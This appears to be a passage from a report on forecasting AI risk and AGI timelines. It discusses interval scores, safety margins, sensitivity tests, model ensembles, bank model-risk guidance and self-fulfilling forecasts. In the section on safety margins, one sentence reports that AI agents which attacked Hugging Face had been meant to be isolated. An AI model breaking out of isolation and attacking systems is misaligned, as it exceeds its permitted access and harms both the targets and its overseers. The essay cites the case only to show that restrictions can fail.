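Risk models are harder to backtest. According to Jackson and colleagues, sources often disagree about how much damage past cyberattacks caused. As criminals adopt AI, it also becomes harder to observe what they would achieve without it. And no one can fully test a model of a catastrophe until the catastrophe it is supposed to help prevent has happened.

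Experiments can still test parts of a model. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who relied on their impressions would have wrongly assumed a speed-up. A later METR experiment did find a small speed-up, so such tests need repeating as the tools improve.

### Preparing for extremes without a precise probability

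Planners can prepare for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for even if they consider it unlikely. They advise governments to plan responses to AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, including some in which AGI arrives soon.

Bank stress tests use the same idea. The bank assumes a deep recession and calculates its losses, instead of estimating the chance of a recession. But the calculated losses will be wrong if the model that turns the scenario into losses is wrong. A test before 2008 that assumed a 20% nationwide fall in house prices would have needed default rates and correlations for a falling market, and the available data came from a rising one.

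Forecasters can also report a whole distribution instead of a single date or an average. To reward honest distributions, organisers can use an interval score, which adds the width of a forecaster's interval to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the interval and the result. Suppose one forecaster predicts a test score between 10 and 30, and another predicts one between 5 and 60. If the result is 20, their interval scores are 20 and 55. If the result is 40, the first forecaster misses by 10 and gets an interval score of 220, while the second still gets 55.

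| Actual test score | Interval of 10 to 30 | Interval of 5 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 55 |
| 50 | 420 | 55 |

The narrow interval scores better when it contains the result, but much worse when it misses. Scores like this can discourage overconfidence on questions that resolve often. They are little help in judging forecasts of the most extreme outcomes, because a forecaster would need thousands of results to test a claim about a 1-in-1,000 event.

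Safety margins can protect against harm even when the probability estimates are wrong. An engineer who expects a beam to carry one tonne may design it for three, so that it holds even if the load is moderately heavier than expected. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and they recommend the same for AI. They credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, though its effect is hard to separate from those of better equipment and training.

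AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees. They train their systems rather than designing each part, so they have no complete blueprint they could use to prove that a system will never do something. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. In the meantime, a company can restrict a system's access, but restrictions can fail, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Setting a safety margin also requires some idea of the largest load, and nobody knows what that is for advanced AI.

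### Testing inputs together and combining models

The simplest way to find hidden dependencies between forecasts is to list their inputs side by side. Sarma and colleagues propose a public record of the assumptions in all the leading models. The record would show, for example, that two reruns of Davidson's model share his equations and Epoch AI's data, and that the AI Futures forecasts of April 2025 and April 2026 both rely heavily on METR's time horizons. Together, these four forecasts provide much less evidence than four independent ones would. The record would not show how much the modellers influenced each other, so it would not provide the correlation needed to calculate the effective number of forecasters.

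Sensitivity tests that change one input at a time can also mislead. In the medium-horizon example from Biological Anchors, the required training run becomes affordable about 20 years after 2025. The table replaces three of Cotra's growth rates with the later estimates used by Genewein and colleagues, and again ignores the ceiling on spending.

| Growth rate replaced | Years earlier, if replaced alone | Share of the joint effect |
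|---|---|---|
| Spending (2.5x a year) | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute per dollar (1.5x a year) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (3x a year) | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Total | 19.9 | 12.6 |

Adding the separate effects would put the training run a couple of months after the start of 2025. Replacing all three rates together gives about 7.5 years, because a faster rate saves less time when the others are already fast. The last column divides the joint effect using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts provide the numbers. If they do, the model is at least consistent, although it may still be wrong.

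A joint test should also include events that affect several inputs at once. If a credit crisis stopped spending from growing, the wait would rise from 7.5 years to 12 under the later growth rates. If companies then also ran fewer experiments, and algorithms took twice as long to achieve each halving, the wait would rise to 19 years. A program that varies spending and algorithms independently would rarely produce that combination. The modeller still has to guess how strongly spending and algorithmic progress are connected.

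#### Ensembles

An ensemble combines models with different structural assumptions. Participants in the workshop expected AI risk modelling to need several models. If the models' results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Models that give different estimates of risk can still support the same decision. For instance, two estimates of cyberattack damage might differ tenfold, but both imply that better backups would help more than staff training.

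Bayesian model averaging combines forecasts by giving more weight to models that have predicted the data well. Jackson and colleagues report that in weather forecasting it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than an unweighted ensemble. AI forecasters have much less data to base the weights on. The four growth curves in the re-analysis of METR's data fitted about equally well, so the weights would depend mostly on what the modeller believed beforehand. If one curve gives a 90% chance of a one-month time horizon by a certain date and another gives almost no chance, equal weights produce a combined forecast of 45%, but a modeller who puts 80% of the weight on the faster curve gets 72%.

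Each week, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts of deaths from dozens of research groups into an ensemble. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the ensemble with 27 individual models from April 2020 to October 2021 in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. About a third of the individual models failed to beat a simple baseline, and errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

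This is good evidence for combining forecasts of next year's AI test scores, since researchers could evaluate those forecasts in the same way. It is weaker evidence for combining forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The hub's groups received new death counts every week and could correct their models, but AGI forecasters won't learn the date until AGI arrives. Averaging also can't remove an error that every model shares.

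### Who checks the models

Banks have had official guidance on checking their models for years, but the guidance, like the models, can become outdated. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced a 2011 version and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

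The new guidance keeps the main elements of the old one, including independent validation, ongoing monitoring, documentation and oversight of outside suppliers. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* explains that banks should check a model more closely if they rely on it for important decisions or if it covers a lot of money. They should also consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, economic scenarios or suppliers. Checking for combined risk would have helped rating agencies before 2008, when one group's ratings became another group's inputs.

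The banking agencies' revised guidance on model risk management sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies have said they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The head of the American Bankers Association said it excludes generative AI and AI agents, about which the agencies plan to gather information. The guidance is a useful checklist for AI forecasters, but its existence doesn't prove that validation makes models more accurate.

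Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act and provide the most advanced general-purpose models commit to modelling systemic risks as well as estimating them. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on what it means. Two companies could therefore follow the Code in good faith and produce results that can't be compared.

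To make such models easier to check, some workshop participants wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Auditors should not also sell services to the companies whose models they audit, and Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of auditors as a topic for research. Both measures are meant to prevent the kind of conflict of interest that the rating agencies had when issuers chose and paid them.

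Outside checks require access to information that could help attackers or embarrass a company. Participants suggested publishing a model's general structure and sharing sensitive details only with trusted organisations. They also proposed legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before fixing it.

Jackson and colleagues considered a body for the whole field like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models built by independent groups. They caution that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to press for low estimates of risk.

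### When forecasts change the outcome

Even an independent check may misjudge a forecast that affects what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and companies feared falling behind. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Forecasts of AGI may affect the outcomes they predict. Early dates can attract money and talent to AI, while late dates can discourage investment or make governments complacent. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 persuades investors to pay for the computers that make it possible, the forecast will look accurate in a backtest even if its reasoning was poor. A warning may look wrong because people acted on it and prevented what it predicted.

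This effect can be useful, since a shared timeline helps companies and governments coordinate safety research. Forecasters can account for some of it by making conditional forecasts, as the RAND report recommends for other reasons. For example, a forecast that gives an accident a 20% chance under current rules and 5% under stricter ones helps a government more than a single figure. But only one set of rules will apply, so nobody can check the other forecast against events.

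### The cost of the safeguards

Many of these safeguards take time, and some forecasters think there is little left. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of the research they propose will finish too late to matter. They still recommend starting, because they think building forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would do far less harm than failing to build it when it is needed. The objection about time applies most to new institutions and long-running measurements. A modeller can write an assumption log or test several inputs together in days or weeks, so these safeguards are worthwhile even if AGI is only two years away.

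Planning for extremes can justify almost any expense if the possible disaster is large enough. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $10 billion precaution pays for itself on average if it lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000. No existing model can detect such a small change. The same arithmetic can support opposite policies, since one person may fear that AI will advance too fast and another that restrictions will leave defenders without the AI tools they need.

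The RAND report describes this objection and lists easily overlooked drawbacks, such as rules that favour large companies and research that never takes place. It favours measures that are useful in many futures, including technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. It also suggests matching decisions to evidence, with security measures based on what AI systems can already do and on the shorter plausible timelines. Support for workers can depend on observed effects on jobs, provided governments have built the necessary programmes in advance.

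This is a sensible way to choose among precautions, but it does not determine how much to spend on them. A government that funds AI testing has less money for other things, and a measure that helps in every scenario may still help too little to be worth its cost. Officials still have to judge, at least roughly, how likely the scenarios are.
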